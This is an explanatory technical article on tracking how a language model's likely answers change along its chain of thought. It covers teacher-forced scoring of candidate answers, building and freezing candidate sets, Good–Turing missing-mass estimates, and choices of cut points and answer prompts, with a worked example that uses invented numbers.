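# Scoring candidate answers by their likelihood after each step of a language model's reasoning

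## What the method measures

Many large language models write out their reasoning before they answer a question, and the answer they would give can change several times along the way. Scoring candidate answers by likelihood tracks those changes on open-ended questions, which have no list of options. A researcher first has the model answer the question in several complete runs and collects the answers into a fixed list. The researcher then cuts one piece of reasoning at many points and computes the probability the model assigns to each listed answer at each point, which gives one curve per answer. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities for any supplied text, which usually means using a model with public weights.

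### From tokens to whole answers

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model outputs a probability for every possible next word. A program generates text by drawing one word from those probabilities, adding it to the context and repeating. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, but Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words.

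Next-token probabilities are enough to give a probability to any string. In the textbook's running example the context is "So long and thanks for". The word "all" follows with probability 0.44, and once "all" stands in the context, "the" follows with probability 0.77. The continuation "all the" therefore has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The chain rule of probability extends this multiplication to strings of any length. For an answer a made of the tokens a₁ to aₘ, after a context x:

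P(a | x) = P(a₁ | x) × P(a₂ | x, a₁) × … × P(aₘ | x, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

In practice programs add the logarithms of the factors, because the product soon becomes too small to store accurately.

A researcher can read these factors without waiting for the model to produce the answer by chance. Teacher forcing means feeding the model a prescribed string and reading the probability it gives each token, without letting it generate. The term comes from training, where Jurafsky and Martin use it for supplying the correct preceding words at every position, regardless of what the model predicted. Scoring applies the same operation to a trained model without changing its weights. After the question "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" a researcher can supply "Charles Darwin" and read the probability of "Charles", then that of "Darwin" after "Charles". The researcher can score "Alfred Wallace" the same way,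 even though that answer might not appear in a thousand samples.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while reasoning, before its final answer. Researchers first obtained it by prompting, and developers now train models to produce it, typically on problems whose answers a program can check. A full rollout is one sampled run from the question through the reasoning to the final answer. Because sampling is random, two rollouts of the same question can contain different reasoning and end in different answers. A reasoning prefix is the question plus the first part of one chain of thought, cut at a chosen point. For example, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut each chain at every tenth of its length in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*. One model they tested, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, wrote chains of about 2,900 tokens on a set of 500 mathematics problems, so the first prefix typically contained fewer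 than 300 tokens of reasoning.

### From four letters to open answers

The idea of interrupting a chain of thought to ask for the answer goes back to a 2023 paper by Lanham, Chen and colleagues, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They wanted to know how much written reasoning is post-hoc, meaning that the model produces it after the conclusion is settled. They sampled 100 chains of thought for each problem in eight multiple-choice tasks, cut every chain after each sentence, and prompted a 175-billion-parameter assistant model for its answer. They called this early answering and counted how often the shortened chain led to the same answer as the complete one. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

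Later work has applied the test to newer models and other kinds of question. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that Qwen 2.5-3B-Instruct correctly answered 14% of 200 grade-school mathematics problems with numeric answers when stopped after the second step, 27% after the third and 56% after the complete chain. An accuracy curve needs an answer key and treats all wrong answers alike. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) instead records the model's answer after every step, by closing the thinking block and adding a short answer prefix. This shows which answer the model gave at each point, but a single sampled answer doesn't show how likely the alternatives were.

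With multiple choice, the step from one answer to a full distribution is short. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, cut the reasoning of two large models, prompt for a letter, and take the logits for A, B, C and D. A logit is the raw score that the network gives a token before any conversion to probabilities. If z is the logit of a letter, the probability of A among the four is

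q(A) = exp(z of A) / [exp(z of A) + exp(z of B) + exp(z of C) + exp(z of D)]

and likewise for the other letters, so that the four numbers sum to 1. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, use the same formula with one forward pass (one run of the network over the text) per reasoning step. They attribute the feasibility of scoring a single trace in this way to the predefined answer set. Their shortcut also depends on every option having a different first token, which option letters guarantee.

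Open-ended questions have no ready-made list of answers to compare, because a model could write an unlimited number of strings. A single answer also has many wordings, such as "18", "eighteen" and "18 rolls". The first token may not distinguish the candidates. For example, a tokenizer that splits numbers into digits gives 12 and 18 the same first token. The researcher therefore has to supply the list, score whole strings and decide which strings count as the same answer.

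The closest earlier methods score only the correct answer. Wang and Zhu compute the average log-probability of its tokens after each prefix of the reasoning. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar quantity to reward useful reasoning steps during training, and allows for several equivalent wordings of the reference answer. Teacher forcing keeps the scored string the same, so only the prefix varies between measurements. Scoring a list of answers that the model itself reached, right or wrong, removes the need for an answer key. It also shows when a wrong answer becomes more likely and then less likely again.

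### The method in five steps

1. Sample a number of full rollouts of the question.
2. Collect their final answers and fix them as the candidate set, the list of answer strings to score at every prefix.
3. Take one rollout and cut its chain of thought into prefixes.
4. After each prefix, add an answer prompt: fixed text that makes the model answer at once, such as an end-of-thinking tag followed by "The final answer is".
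5. Compute the probability of every candidate by teacher forcing, and repeat at the next prefix.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a language model is asked, "A baker fills three trays with four rolls each and later bakes six more. How many rolls are there?" Of twenty rollouts, fifteen end on 18, four on 12 and one on 13 (the sum of three, four and six), so the candidate answers are 12, 13 and 18. The researcher picks a rollout with three sentences of reasoning and scores the candidates before the first sentence and after each one.

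| Reasoning so far | 12 | 18 | 13 | Any other string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, question only | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| "Three trays of four rolls are 12 rolls." | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| The same, plus "The baker then makes six more." | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| The same, plus "12 + 6 = 18." | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The most likely answer changes from 12 to 18 after the second sentence, before the number 18 appears in the reasoning. Recording only the most likely answer at each point would give 12, 12, 18, 18. This would not show that 18 was almost as likely as 12 at first, then fell further behind before overtaking it.

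The last column shows the covered mass, which is the total probability of the three candidates at each prefix. After the first sentence, the covered mass is 0.80. Dividing the probability of candidate 12 by this total gives it a normalised score of 0.75. The table needs both figures because a normalised score alone doesn't show how much probability lies outside the list.

### Answering now and answering later

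The 0.60 for the answer 12 describes what happens if the reasoning stops at that point, not how often the model would end on 12 if it continued. If it continued, it would very likely reach the six extra rolls and add them.

Two definitions keep these cases apart. Let q be the question, r₁…rₖ the first k tokens of the chain of thought, and s the answer prompt. The immediate-answer distribution gives the probabilities of the answers if the model must answer now:

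Iₖ(a) = P(a | q, r₁…rₖ, s)

The right-hand side can be computed token by token with the chain rule. The string a has to include the token that marks the end of the answer, because otherwise the probability of "1" would include the probability of "18".

The eventual-answer distribution gives the probabilities of the answers if the model continues reasoning from the prefix and answers when it is done:

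Eₖ(a) = Σ P(c | q, r₁…rₖ) × P(a | q, r₁…rₖ, c), summed over every possible continuation c of the reasoning

This second formula follows Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, who apply it to answer labels after a parser has mapped different wordings to one label. They estimate the sum over all continuations by sampling, because it can't be computed in full. Every 16 tokens along a chain, they draw 16 free continuations, which are runs sampled from the prefix with no answer prompt added, and count the answers. A chain of 240 tokens has 16 such checkpoints, including the empty prefix, and so requires 256 additional runs. In their own illustration, support also moves from 12 to 18, but their method tracks eventual answers. For the baker's question, the eventual-answer distribution might put 0.95 on 18 after the first sentence (another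 invented number), while the immediate-answer distribution puts 0.16 on it.

The five-step method estimates the immediate-answer distribution. Calculating the likelihood of one exact string after one exact prompt involves no sampling error. The result is still an estimate of the distribution because researchers use a few strings to represent all the answers a model could give, in all their wordings.

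Which distribution a researcher needs depends on the question. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) study when a model should stop reasoning. They compare two probabilities for the correct answer only: the commitment, which is its probability if the model answers now, and the verdict, which is its probability if the model finishes reasoning. In their example, two chains each have a 50% chance of ending on the correct answer, but answering now would be correct with probability 75% in one chain and 25% in the other. Stopping therefore helps in the first chain and hurts in the second, so deciding whether to stop requires knowing both probabilities.

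Real models show the same separation. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a forecasting model's answer without any reasoning differed from its most common answer after free reasoning on 33% of test questions. Wang and Zhu gave Qwen3-32B the first tenth of its own reasoning on the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. All eight free continuations reached the correct result, −50, but the forced answer, which a model generates when an answer prompt interrupts its reasoning, was 50. The answer prompt itself may cause part of such a gap, because the model's reasoning had not led up to it.

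Papers in this area often describe curves like the ones in the baker example as a model's beliefs. Boppana and colleagues use the word for an answer that they can decode from the network's activations during the reasoning. Wang and Zhu are more careful, describing their measure of when an answer becomes recoverable as behavioural and "not a claim about internal states". Answer scores support the word only in a narrow sense, where a belief is a measured disposition to give a certain answer after a certain prefix and answer prompt. A belief of 0.60 in 12 means that the model, if interrupted at that point and prompted in that way, would write 12 in about six out of ten samples drawn directly from its probabilities. The number has no bearing on whether the model takes 12 to be true in any fuller sense.

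## Collecting answers and fixing the candidate set

The baker example has three curves because twenty rollouts produced three different answers. With ten rollouts, the answer 13 might never have appeared. An answer missing from the list gets no curve, however probable it becomes during the reasoning, so how a researcher builds the list affects every later result.

Some tasks supply the list of candidate answers, as in Yu and colleagues' work. For open-ended questions, *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) takes candidate answers from an external source, such as the question-answering model Macaw, and then looks for a valid chain of evidence for each one. An external list can include answers the model under study would never give and omit answers it often gives. Sampling the model's own answers avoids most of this mismatch.

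### How many rollouts, and at what temperature

Suppose the model ends on a given answer with probability p when it reasons from the question. One rollout misses that answer with probability 1 − p, so N independent rollouts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The table gives this probability for several values of p.

| True frequency p | N = 7 | N = 20 | N = 60 | N = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
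| 0.20 | 21% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 48% | 12% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 70% | 36% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.02 | 87% | 67% | 30% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 82% | 55% | 13% |

A researcher needs about 3/p rollouts to have only a 5% chance of missing an answer that occurs with frequency p. That is about 60 rollouts for a frequency of 0.05 and 300 for a frequency of 0.01.

Published sampling budgets are mostly smaller. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, sample a model's answers to build sets that contain the correct answer with a chosen probability. Their main experiments allowed an average of 7, 20 or 30 samples per question, depending on the benchmark. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) used 32 draws for each of 500 multiple-choice questions. An answer that the model gives 5% of the time has about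 a one in five chance of not appearing in 32 draws. Such an answer matters little for predicting what the model will usually say, but it can matter a great deal in a single trace, where one reasoning error may make it the leading answer.

The frequency p also depends on the sampling settings. The temperature, T, controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1, so T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose that at one point in the reasoning the model gives probability 0.90 to one token and 0.10 to another, which begins a different solution. At T = 0.7, the second token's probability falls to 0.04, and the chance that none of twenty rollouts samples it rises from 12% to 43%.

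Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, can remove the rival altogether. It keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold and sets the probability of every other token to zero. With a threshold of 0.9, the first token reaches the threshold alone, so the rival can't appear at that point however many rollouts are run.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues sample at temperature 0.7 with a threshold of 0.9, and *Rethinking Reasoning Paths* uses a temperature of 1.0 and a threshold of 0.95. *Can We Trust the Teacher?* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), whose training method scores candidate answers along the reasoning, uses a temperature of 1.0 and no threshold. Those last settings are the sensible default for building a candidate set, because answers then occur as often as the model's probabilities imply, and answer scores come from the same probabilities.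 A higher temperature produces more varied answers, which are harmless as candidates, but their frequencies no longer match the model's probabilities at its ordinary settings.

### Extracting the answers

A parser, the program that extracts the final answer from the text, works best when the question asks for a fixed format, such as a last line that contains only the answer. Some runs still end without a readable answer. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues assign these to a separate null category. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths* counts them towards N but excludes them when finding the most common answer. Both methods keep these runs in the total. If the researcher instead discards them and samples replacements, the frequencies describe only the runs that ended with a readable answer.

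Unreadable runs are often unusual. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested models on counting items, including counts beyond each model's measured capacity. On those harder counts, the median correct trace used about 2,100 reasoning tokens. The median trace that returned no integer used about 6,400, and nearly all of these runs hit the token limit. A tight limit therefore removes long, undecided runs, where unusual answers are likely to appear. The researcher can raise the limit, or add the answer prompt to an unfinished run and record the forced answer as a candidate from a different source.

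The reasoning and the answer line can also give different answers. To detect this, *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) had a language model read only the reasoning, not the question or the correct answer, and return the option the reasoning reached, or N if there was no clear conclusion. In one case, after a user asked "Are you sure?", the model's reasoning reached C again but its emitted answer changed to D. A rollout's final answer is the one it emits, so D counts towards the frequencies. C also belongs on the candidate list, because the model may well favour it at some point in the trace.

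### Merging equivalent answers

The fifteen rollouts that end on 18 may word it differently. Unless the researcher merges the wordings, one answer appears as several competitors.

For numbers, a program can convert every answer to an exact fraction, which puts 1/2 and 0.5 in the same group. Rounded values need a tolerance, chosen in advance, to determine whether 0.33 counts as 1/3. For algebraic expressions, a computer algebra system can subtract one answer from the other and test whether the difference simplifies to zero, as it does for x(x + 1) and x² + x. Such systems sometimes fail to simplify an expression that equals zero, so it helps to also evaluate both answers at several random values of x.

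No exact test can determine whether two free-text answers mean the same thing. Noorani and colleagues first convert all answers to lower case and remove articles, punctuation and repeated spaces. This works for names and short phrases but would corrupt mathematical answers, because removing punctuation turns 1/2 into 12 and −3 into 3. They then use LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to check whether two answers have the same meaning, and group those that do.

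Model judges make mistakes, even on mathematics. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that many evaluations use them to decide whether answers such as 1.5 and 3/2 are equal, and cites evidence that they sometimes accept long, incorrect responses. A judge's decisions can also be inconsistent. If it matches A with B and B with C but rejects A with C, the groups depend on the order of the comparisons. Exact rules are therefore safer wherever they exist, with the judge used only for the remaining answers. A candidate list rarely has more than a few dozen entries, so a person can check all the groups by hand.

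Whether two answers are equivalent depends on the question. "1859" and "November 1859" are equivalent answers to a question about the year Darwin published *The Origin of Species*, but only "November 1859" answers a question about the month.

Each group then needs one string to score. Li and colleagues write every candidate in a single canonical form, add a fixed end marker, and use the same string at every point in the trace. A reasonable choice is the most common wording in the rollouts, adjusted to fit the answer prompt. For example, "18" fits better than a full sentence after "The final answer is". All candidates should follow the same format, because comparing "18 rolls" with "12" would partly measure how likely the model is to write the unit. The researcher should choose the strings before seeing any scores and keep the other wordings, since a later correction can sum over them.

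### Estimating what the rollouts missed

The formula (1 − p)ᴺ requires the true frequency of an answer, which the researcher doesn't know for answers that never appeared. The Good–Turing estimate uses the observed counts instead. I. J. Good published it in 1953 after working with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. It estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of all answers not yet seen:

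missing mass ≈ (number of answers seen exactly once) / N

In the baker example, only the answer 13 appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next rollout gives a new answer is 1/20, or 5%.

The formula follows from the probability of seeing an answer exactly once. In N + 1 rollouts, an answer with probability p appears exactly once with probability (N + 1) × p × (1 − p)ᴺ. Summing this over all answers gives the expected number of answers seen once. Dividing by N + 1 gives the sum of p(1 − p)ᴺ, which is the expected probability of the answers that N rollouts missed. *Forking* (2026) gives this identity for continuations of a text. It also notes that dividing the number of outcomes seen once in N draws by N estimates the missing mass after N − 1 draws. As an estimate for N draws, the result is slightly too high on average, and after one draw it always equals 1.

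A researcher can use the estimate to detect a long tail of rare answers. After twenty rollouts, an answer with a frequency of 0.20 contributes only 0.002 to the expected missing mass. Ten answers with a frequency of 0.02 each have the same combined frequency, but together they contribute 0.13. In that case, the researcher would see several answers once each and know that the list was incomplete.

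With few rollouts the estimate is very rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz: with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate lies within

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

of the true missing mass. At 95% confidence and N = 20 this margin is 1.18, which rules out nothing, since a probability can't exceed 1. At N = 60 it is 0.67, and a margin of 0.05 takes more than 10,000 rollouts. The guarantee covers the worst case, and typical errors are much smaller. Even so, a second stray answer in the baker example would have doubled the estimate, and an estimate of zero wouldn't show that the list was complete.

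Merging errors also affect the estimate. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) explains that paraphrases left in separate groups increase the number of items seen once, so the estimate becomes an upper bound on what is missing. A judge that merges too freely lowers the estimate, which is worse here because the list then looks more complete than it is.

The counts can also be used to decide when to stop sampling. Noorani and colleagues estimate how much one more rollout would reduce the missing mass as 2 × (number of answers seen exactly twice) / N², and stop once this estimate is small enough. If three answers have appeared exactly twice in twenty rollouts, one more rollout should reduce the missing mass by about 0.015. The estimate is zero before any answer has repeated, so in practice the rule needs a minimum number of rollouts.

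The covered mass can be low during the reasoning even when the missing mass is low, because the missing mass concerns the answers the model eventually gives, while the covered mass concerns the answers it would give immediately. In the baker example, the missing mass is about 0.05, but strings outside the list hold 0.40 of the probability before the first sentence of reasoning. The researcher therefore has to check the covered mass at every prefix.

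### Answers that lead only in the middle of a trace

Sampling more rollouts from the question won't find an answer that is the most likely one partway through the reasoning but never the final answer. Suppose that every rollout of the baker question that passed through 12 went on to add the six extra rolls. Then 12 would never occur as a final answer, so its p would be zero and (1 − p)ᴺ would equal 1 for every N. The candidate set would contain only 13 and 18. After the first sentence, these have probabilities of 0.04 and 0.16, which gives 18 a normalised score of 0.80. Its score would also be 0.80 before the first sentence, and 0.95 after the second. The chart would show 18 in the lead throughout, even though the model would answer 12 six times out of ten if interrupted after the first sentence. The only warning would be the covered mass, which is 0.20 at that point.

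Models do abandon answers in real traces. In *A minimal probe of task modeling*, 140 of 697 incorrect traces repeated nearly the same count until the token budget ran out, and some of them reached the correct value along the way. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues rank answers using free continuations. They call a trace a "failed rescue" if the correct answer doesn't lead at first, takes the lead later and has lost it by the end, and an "escape" if the correct answer leads at the start but not at the end. Rollouts from the question would normally find the correct answer in an escape, because it is the most common result at the start, but could miss it in a failed rescue.

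The easiest remedy is to add answers stated in the trace. A program or a language model reads the reasoning and lists every value stated as an answer, which in the baker example includes 12. Reasoning also contains many intermediate results. For example, one model in the counting study stopped its tally at 93 and then settled on 198, the correct count. Including 93 would do little harm, because a candidate with almost no probability barely changes the normalised scores of the others. Omissions are a bigger problem. In 434 of the 697 incorrect traces, the visible reasoning gave no way to derive the integer that the model returned, so the text alone does not reliably show what the model is about to answer.

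The researcher can also ask for answers directly by appending the answer prompt to each prefix and sampling a few forced answers. This source suits the method best because the answers come from the same immediate-answer distribution that the scores measure. If the model would answer 12 with probability 0.60, at least one of five forced answers will be 12 about 99% of the time, and each answer takes only a few tokens.

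A variant takes the most likely first tokens after the answer prompt and completes each into a full answer. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) studied small models that reason in internal vectors instead of text. When these models answered a grade-school mathematics problem incorrectly, the correct answer was among their ten most likely tokens 46% to 56% of the time, depending on the model. Completing those ten tokens would therefore have added the correct answer to the candidate set in about half of the failures, although larger models that reason in text may behave differently.

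Finding candidates by their first tokens works poorly when several answers share a first token, as 12, 13 and 18 can. If the program completes each first token with the most likely continuation, it finds only one of the three. Sampling whole forced answers avoids this problem.

Rollouts from intermediate prefixes take the most compute of any source of candidate answers. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts each sampled chain at a fixed fraction of its length, generates one or more continuations, and groups their answers with the original answer. It found that the new answer matches the original more often when the original is correct. Continuing chains that ended on a wrong answer should therefore produce more new candidates than continuing correct ones.

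Most free continuations from the first sentence of the baker trace would reach 18, so they could miss 12, just as rollouts from the question do. For a study of immediate answers, forced answers take less compute and are better targeted. Continuations are worth the extra compute when the researcher also wants the eventual-answer distribution.

### Pooling the sources and freezing the set

Li and colleagues combine several of these sources. Their method trains a model by giving separate credit to each reasoning step, and it uses answer scores to decide whether a step moved the model towards the correct answer. They divide a rollout into steps and build one candidate set for the whole rollout:

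A = canon({a⁺, aᵣ} ∪ T ∪ D₀ ∪ D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₘ)

Here a⁺ is the correct answer, aᵣ is the rollout's final answer, and T contains the valid answers stated in the rollout's text. D₀ to Dₘ contain the answers proposed at each step boundary, from the start of the reasoning to its end. At each boundary, the program adds the answer prompt, takes a fixed number of the most likely first tokens, and turns the admissible ones into complete answers. The function canon puts all the answers in canonical form and removes duplicates. The program uses the first-token probabilities only to find candidates, and scores the complete strings separately.

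For the baker trace, a⁺ and aᵣ are both 18, and T contains 12 and 18. The proposals might add 13, which would give the same set as the twenty rollouts did.

Anyone who copies this design has to choose how many first tokens to keep at each boundary and report the number, because the paper's table of training settings doesn't list it. They also have to decide whether to add final answers from more rollouts. The formula uses the final answer of only one, but the mathematics training samples four per question, so adding the other three answers would require no further generation. A study that pools sources in this way should compute the Good–Turing estimate only from the rollouts that start at the question, because the estimate assumes independent draws from one distribution.

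After building the set, Li and colleagues freeze it and score the same candidates at every boundary. Otherwise, a change in the list could look like a change in the model. Suppose a researcher adds each answer to the baker example only when it first becomes likely, starting with 12 and 13 and adding 18 after the second sentence. The normalised score of 12 would fall from 0.94 after the first sentence to 0.30 after the second. With all three candidates present from the start, it falls from 0.75 to 0.30. Part of the larger fall comes from adding 18 to the denominator.

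Freezing the set introduces some hindsight, because the program scores answers that first appear late in the trace at the early prefixes too. Li and colleagues allow this but add no later reasoning to the context. The score of 0.24 for 18 before the first sentence of the baker trace therefore reflects the model at that point, when the context contains only the question and the answer prompt. Hindsight affects only the researcher's choice to score 18.

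When the candidate set is built from the whole trace, the normalised score at an early prefix depends on answers found later in the trace. Two researchers who stop reading at different points can therefore report different normalised scores for the same prefix. Unnormalised probabilities don't have this problem. A monitor that runs while the model is still reasoning can't use such a set and needs a list prepared beforehand, for example from separate rollouts of the question. The set also always contains the trace's final answer, so at least one curve will usually finish high. Because that rise is expected, the useful information is when it happens and which answers the curve overtakes.

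Li and colleagues build a separate candidate set for each trace. This works for comparing steps within one trace, but normalised scores from two traces of the same question have different denominators. To compare traces, the researcher should pool the candidates from all of them into one frozen set for the question.

A candidate set needs at least two answers, because the normalised score of a single candidate is always 1. When the correct answer has no valid competitor, Li and colleagues treat the measurement as inconclusive and use whether the whole rollout succeeded instead. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) deals with a similar problem by sampling several rollouts of each yes-or-no question and keeping only the questions that produced both answers, before scoring "Yes" and "No" at each step. Its results therefore describe questions on which the model is divided. Dropping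 questions with unanimous rollouts from an open-ended study would limit the findings in the same way, and would make the model look less decided than it usually is.

### Adding the correct answer

Sometimes no rollout reaches the correct answer. Noorani and colleagues account for this with an "Everything Else" label for all answers that the model hasn't produced. On grade-school mathematics problems, their method still had to include this label in about 16% of its answer sets to reach its 95% coverage target. A study with an answer key should report how often the correct answer was absent from the rollouts. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths* does this by checking whether any of the N draws contains the correct answer.

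Li and colleagues always add the correct answer to the candidate set, because their method measures support for it against all the other candidates. In a descriptive study, adding it is optional, but doing so can distinguish a model that came close to giving the correct answer before favoring another from a model that never gave it any support. These two cases would look the same if the set contained only wrong answers. The correct answer is only scored as a string and never appears in the prompt.

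Normalising can make a correct answer that was added to the set look much more likely than it is. Suppose that the correct answer has probability 0.02, the only other candidate has 0.03, and the remaining 0.95 belongs to strings outside the set. The correct answer then has a normalised score of 0.40, although the model would give it only once in fifty forced answers. The researcher should show the unnormalised probability beside the normalised score and mark the candidate as one that the model didn't produce. The researcher should also use the same rule for every question, because adding the correct answer only where the rollouts failed would change the denominator only on the hardest questions.

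An added answer's score can also rise because the reasoning makes it clearer that the answer is an integer of a certain size, which makes many such integers more likely. To help detect this, the researcher adds a control candidate, a wrong answer of the same form that no rollout reached, such as 17 in the baker example, and compares the two curves. Li and colleagues generate wrong answers for a different experiment, but their method would work here. Their problems have answers between 0 and 999, so they add a pseudo-random number from 1 to 999 to the correct answer and keep the remainder after division by 1,000. The result always has the right form and never equals the correct answer.

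## Cutting the reasoning and choosing the answer prompt

After fixing the candidate set, the researcher must choose where to cut the reasoning and what answer prompt to add at each cut. The cuts determine which changes of answer the curves can show. The answer prompt affects every score because the immediate-answer distribution is defined for one exact prompt.

### Where to cut

Recent studies often cut the reasoning after each sentence. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) split the chain of thought at terminal punctuation, so a chain of n sentences gives n + 1 prefixes, from the question alone to the complete reasoning. Cutting there is convenient because each sentence usually makes a single claim or finishes a single operation, so a reader can see which one came just before a jump in a score. If the model's answer changes partway through a sentence,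 the sentence end dates the change slightly too late, as Scalena and colleagues note.

Splitting mathematical text into sentences needs some care. A program that cuts at every full stop will break 3.5 in two, and one that ignores line breaks will treat ten lines of algebra as one sentence. Cutting the text and tokenizing each piece again can also produce a prefix whose tokens differ from the ones the model wrote. It is safer to cut the original token sequence right after the token that contains each sentence end.

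Boppana and colleagues cut at blank lines, which gives one prefix per paragraph. This takes fewer measurements but can miss an answer that is likely only partway through a paragraph. If the three sentences of the baker trace formed one paragraph, the researcher would score the candidates only before and after it. They would see the probability of 12 fall from 0.30 to 0.01 and miss its peak of 0.60.

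Cutting at fixed fractions, such as the tenths that Wang and Zhu use, gives every trace the same number of points to score and makes long and short traces easy to average. It requires knowing the total length, so a program can't use it while the model is still reasoning. The intervals also grow with the trace, so a tenth of a long trace can contain both a mistake and its correction.

More cuts help only where the answers are changing. Wang and Zhu also tried a finer grid on 50 mathematics problems, with 13 cuts between 2% and 50% of the chain. The share of correct forced answers stayed between 29% and 38% throughout the first tenth, then rose to 91% by the halfway point. On average, the extra cuts in the first tenth revealed little and would have been more useful between 10% and 50%.

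The table compares the computation these choices require for a chain of 2,900 tokens with three candidates, at 20 tokens per sentence and 80 per paragraph. It includes the question-only and complete prefixes.

| Cut | Prefixes | Strings to score | Can stop mid-sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 16 tokens | 183 | 549 | Yes |
| Every sentence | 146 | 438 | No |
| Every paragraph | 38 | 114 | No |
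| Every tenth | 11 | 33 | Yes |

These strings are short, and a program can reuse its computation on the reasoning they share, so cutting at every sentence is feasible when studying finished traces. Scalena and colleagues think it requires too much computation for locating changes in practical use, where each new trace would need up to n + 1 runs of the network.

Researchers can score fewer prefixes by searching for the points where the leading answer changes. They score every tenth sentence, find neighbouring cuts with different leading answers, and repeatedly halve the interval between them. For a trace of 100 sentences, this takes 11 prefixes plus at most four more for each change, instead of 101. The search works well for a single lasting change. In traces from the model gpt-oss-20b, the largest one-sentence rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, according to Scalena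 and colleagues, although they kept only traces in which reasoning had raised confidence substantially. The search will miss an answer that takes the lead and loses it again between two of the initial cuts.

Words such as "wait" and "actually" don't reliably show where the changes occur. Scalena and colleagues found these words at similar rates before and after the answer settled. Cutting the reasoning only at these words would also make it impossible to tell whether changes occur there more often than elsewhere.

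Cutting the reasoning into small steps introduces short-lived changes in the answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Qwen3-4B changed its forced answer an average of 7.15 times per trace on numeric questions. The average fell to 1.64 under a smoothing rule that accepts a new answer only after it has lasted for a set number of sentences. Such a rule records each change late, by two sentences if an answer has to last three. It also can't distinguish a real but brief change from two candidates with nearly equal scores, such as 0.41 and 0.40, trading places. The scores show the difference, so the researcher should keep the unsmoothed scores and inspect them before removing any changes.

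### Stopping in the middle of a calculation

Cutting the reasoning at a fixed token count can break up a number. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, for example, the cut can fall after "12 + 6 = 1", so the answer prompt follows an unfinished 18. The scores then partly reflect how the model handles cut-off text. Moving each cut forward to the end of the sentence removes this problem with almost no downside, and the researcher can still plot the results by the fraction of tokens.

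A cut at the end of a sentence can still fall in the middle of a calculation. After the first complete sentence of the baker trace, the model still gives the highest likelihood to 12, which is an intermediate result.

Wang and Zhu give a similar example from a real trace. The problem defines f(x) = 2ˣ and asks for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))). The correct answer is 256, but when forced to answer after a tenth of its reasoning, the model gave 4, which is f(f(1)). They examined 208 cases in which Qwen3-32B usually reached the correct answer if it continued but gave a wrong one when interrupted. About 30% of the wrong answers were recognisable intermediate results, 11% had errors such as a wrong sign, and 59% were outputs of one or two characters. Because the reasoning was cut at fixed fractions, these figures don't separate errors caused by cutting a line partway through from errors caused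 by stopping before the calculation was finished.

Free continuations are less sensitive to the exact cut, since the model can finish the line or redo it. In a test on 50 problems, Wang and Zhu removed the last fifth of each prefix that ended at the 10% mark. The average share of correct free continuations fell only from 97.5% to 96.0%. This is not evidence that answer scores are equally stable, because a model that must answer at once cannot finish or redo the line first.

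### Closing the thinking block

Many reasoning models separate their reasoning from their answer with special tokens. Qwen3-14B ends its reasoning with a closing tag, while gpt-oss-20b switches from an analysis channel to a final reply channel. The researcher has to insert the markers used by the model under study and encode them as special tokens. Otherwise, the tokenizer may split the same characters into ordinary text tokens, which the model has not learned to treat as the end of its reasoning.

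Closing the reasoning block puts the candidate where the model normally writes its answer. If the block stays open, "the final answer is 12" is one more line of reasoning, which the model could go on to reject. The same sentence can therefore get different scores in the two positions. Scalena and colleagues insert the end-of-thinking marker before their answer sentence. Wang and Zhu's formula adds the same sentence directly to the reasoning, with no marker. Their results come from different prompts, though the prompts would look the same if only the sentence were quoted.

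A model that normally reasons for thousands of tokens rarely stops after one sentence, so closing the block early creates a context unlike anything the model would produce itself. Boppana and colleagues suggest that this is why forced answers worked badly for small models. They compared forced answers with probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from the network's internal activations. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probes were far more accurate across the whole trace. For models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the accuracy of forced answers fell in the second half of the reasoning, so an abrupt stop can distort late measurements as well as early ones.

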